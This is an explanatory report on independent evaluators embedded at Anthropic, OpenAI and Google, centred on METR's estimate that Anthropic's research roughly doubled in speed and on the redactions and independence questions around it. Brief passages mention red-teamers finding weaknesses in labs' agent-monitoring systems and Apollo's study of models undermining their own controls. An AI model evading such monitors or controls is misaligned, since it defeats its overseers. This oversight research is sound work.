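In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started working under those terms. The team has six people, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them equipment and desks in its offices.

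A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the main terms:

- METR's access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues.
- METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them.
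- Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture.
- METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms that gave METR less freedom, although METR published it five days after the announcement. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked the review altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, however, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

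### How fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

METR's largest study of Anthropic so far came out on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It also saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that it neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

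Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Open-ended research may not have sped up as much.

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
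| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The index, Anthropic's version of one devised by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025. Suppose it rose by 10 points a year before and 19 after (invented numbers). The ratio would be 19 ÷ 10, or 1.9. But if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, and its normal pace was 13 points a year, the ratio would be 19 ÷ 13, or about 1.5. METR considered this possibility, which is one reason to treat the estimate as rough. The confidence interval doesn't account for it, because the interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score.

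METR then ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic's own researchers didn't agree on the share. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is hard to reconcile with a doubling unless most of the time goes on something else, such as waiting for training runs.

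### What the August report left out

Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the policy's threshold. It was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa.

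METR calculated the 1.97 from one of the indicators in this private version. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

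A reviewer who checked only procedure would probably have passed the August report. Anthropic estimated the acceleration, compared it with the threshold and published its honest best guess. But the report left out the doubt that mattered most, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't settle whether a doubling is the right threshold or triggers strong enough precautions, because those are questions about the standard.

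Anthropic didn't dispute much of this. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It had warned investors that it might do so before METR published, but it had presumably seen METR's draft by then, so the review may still have influenced the declaration.

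### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. They still have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR puts it.

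Anthropic said it withheld the missing details because they could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the information was commercially sensitive. Anyone worried about AI progress accelerating also has a safety reason not to publish instructions. Outsiders can't tell whether commercial or safety concerns led to a particular redaction.

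The redactions also look broader than the October agreement suggests. METR states that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the November assessment, whereas the agreement limited redactions to a few narrow categories. METR had begun work two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, which may explain the difference. The next assessment will be a better test of whether Anthropic keeps to the narrower list.

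How much is redacted also depends on the subject. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review of misalignment. Redactions mostly didn't affect the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside four companies might go rogue. But the best evidence of how quickly a company is improving its models is often a description of its methods, which rivals would want. Redaction is therefore likely to be heaviest on accelerating research, where Amodei and others think the danger is greatest.

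A partial solution would be to give a second evaluator the same access and let it publish whether it agrees with METR. That would test METR's judgement without revealing secrets, though each extra team increases the risk of a leak. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents at METR this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but companies can reasonably worry about leaks.

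### Reviewers at OpenAI and Google

Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors, each with a defined project: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Company | Reviewers | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR; also SecureBio and Accenture | Ongoing, for six METR staff, similar to that of internal risk teams |
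| OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire | A pilot with separate projects, such as six Apollo staff for four months and a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Google | METR, in early 2026 | Part of a one-month pilot study that also covered Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI |

Apollo's project is the broader of the two whose length is known. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it will investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether training encourages them to. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and manipulation.

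These questions are useful, but the terms fall short of what Altman offered. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but thought the company was retreating from the pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September, whose commitments are weaker.

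Narrow projects can still turn up problems. In October a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. Reading the companies' own descriptions of these safeguards could not have replaced testing them directly.

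Google also promised to work with outside evaluators when it signed the White House accord. METR's early-2026 pilot covered Google's internal use of AI agents, but a month-long study of four companies provides much less scrutiny than a team working inside one of them.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

A reviewer who depends on the company for income has a reason to be lenient. Companies pay their own financial auditors and seem to avoid those who report weak controls. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November study. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August, so it can withstand losing a company's goodwill. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

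METR also depends on AI companies for access, which each company can withdraw. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

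Gyges wrote before the November findings, in which METR contradicted Anthropic on the threshold that mattered most. That is some evidence that friendly reviewers can still be candid, but it doesn't answer the point about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss those examiners.

Replacing METR with people who have no ties to the industry would be difficult, because few people have the expertise. Of the contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives companies' risk summaries. Rules can limit the harm these ties cause. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest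 and cooling-off periods. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review and approve the reviewer, which gives the managers whose work is under review slightly less control over the choice.

The right to publish matters because a veto distorts the overall record, even if every published review is honest. If, for example, reviewers write ten reports and the company blocks the three that are critical, the public sees only the seven favourable ones. In Grossman and Milgrom's theory, readers would treat a missing review as bad news, but they can do that only if they know the review took place. Announcing each review in advance would therefore help even where the company keeps a veto. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI includes a related protection, which lets Apollo explain publicly what limits it worked under.

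### Proposals for regular checks

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed that an independent party regularly assess whether a company follows its own safety framework. They expected such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They discussed drawbacks, including leaks, expense and damage to the company's reputation, and set out options ranging from minimal to comprehensive reviews. The reviews would mainly check procedure, and they would suit disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

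The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR's November study fell well short of the highest level because Anthropic could refuse requests. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR said its practices wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game them.

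Such labels would help readers distinguish a six-week visit from a permanent team. But they describe only the quality of the audit, so a company could earn the highest level for following a very weak framework.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the most ambitious plan, an industry body that would write the standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the talks on September 15. According to the Chinese news outlet 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would turn companies' voluntary promises into specific standards, support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and decide who is qualified to audit a laboratory. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group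 Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to start it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The companies first wanted federal oversight but now plan to go ahead without it, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. That removes much of what makes FINRA effective, because the SEC supervises FINRA and brokers who deal with the public have to join. An AI company could presumably stay out. Meta may well do so, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Companies would also help decide who may audit them.

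The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would require developers to embed outside evaluators, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). This would address the problem of revocable access. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators need more than access. She warned that without agreed measurements, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix what evaluators find, their work could end up as "a checkbox exercise".

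### Certifying a weak standard

An auditor who confirms that a company followed a weak framework may make things worse by making the framework look better than it is. Responsible Care had this weakness even after it added outside certification, and AI frameworks with phrases like "appropriate safeguards" are even easier to satisfy.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has a similar concern about the enthusiasm for audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She thinks outsiders should spend less effort checking claims and more producing evidence, as scientists do, and should publish as much of it as they can.

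Publishing the evidence is also the best reply to the objection. Reviewers who publish their evidence, rather than only a verdict of "compliant", give others the means to raise the standard. Cotra expects rivals to copy safety methods once they can read about them in enough detail. Managers of American factories seem to have learned from one another's emissions figures in a similar way. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from developing AI quickly, could join the argument over standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

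METR's reviews have already improved some of Anthropic's reporting. While METR was reviewing its reports in March and May, Anthropic prepared revised versions of them. In May METR also recommended that Anthropic report evidence that gives earlier warning of accelerating progress. By August the private risk report contained such indicators, though Anthropic may have been planning them anyway.

Cases where a review has raised a standard are harder to find. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research became harder to reach in July, two months after METR criticised the company for paying too little attention to partial acceleration. Cotra's argument also depends on evidence that others can read. Competitors and outside scientists received METR's verdict on the speed of AI research without most of the evidence they would need to build a shared standard, which may be most urgent in this area.
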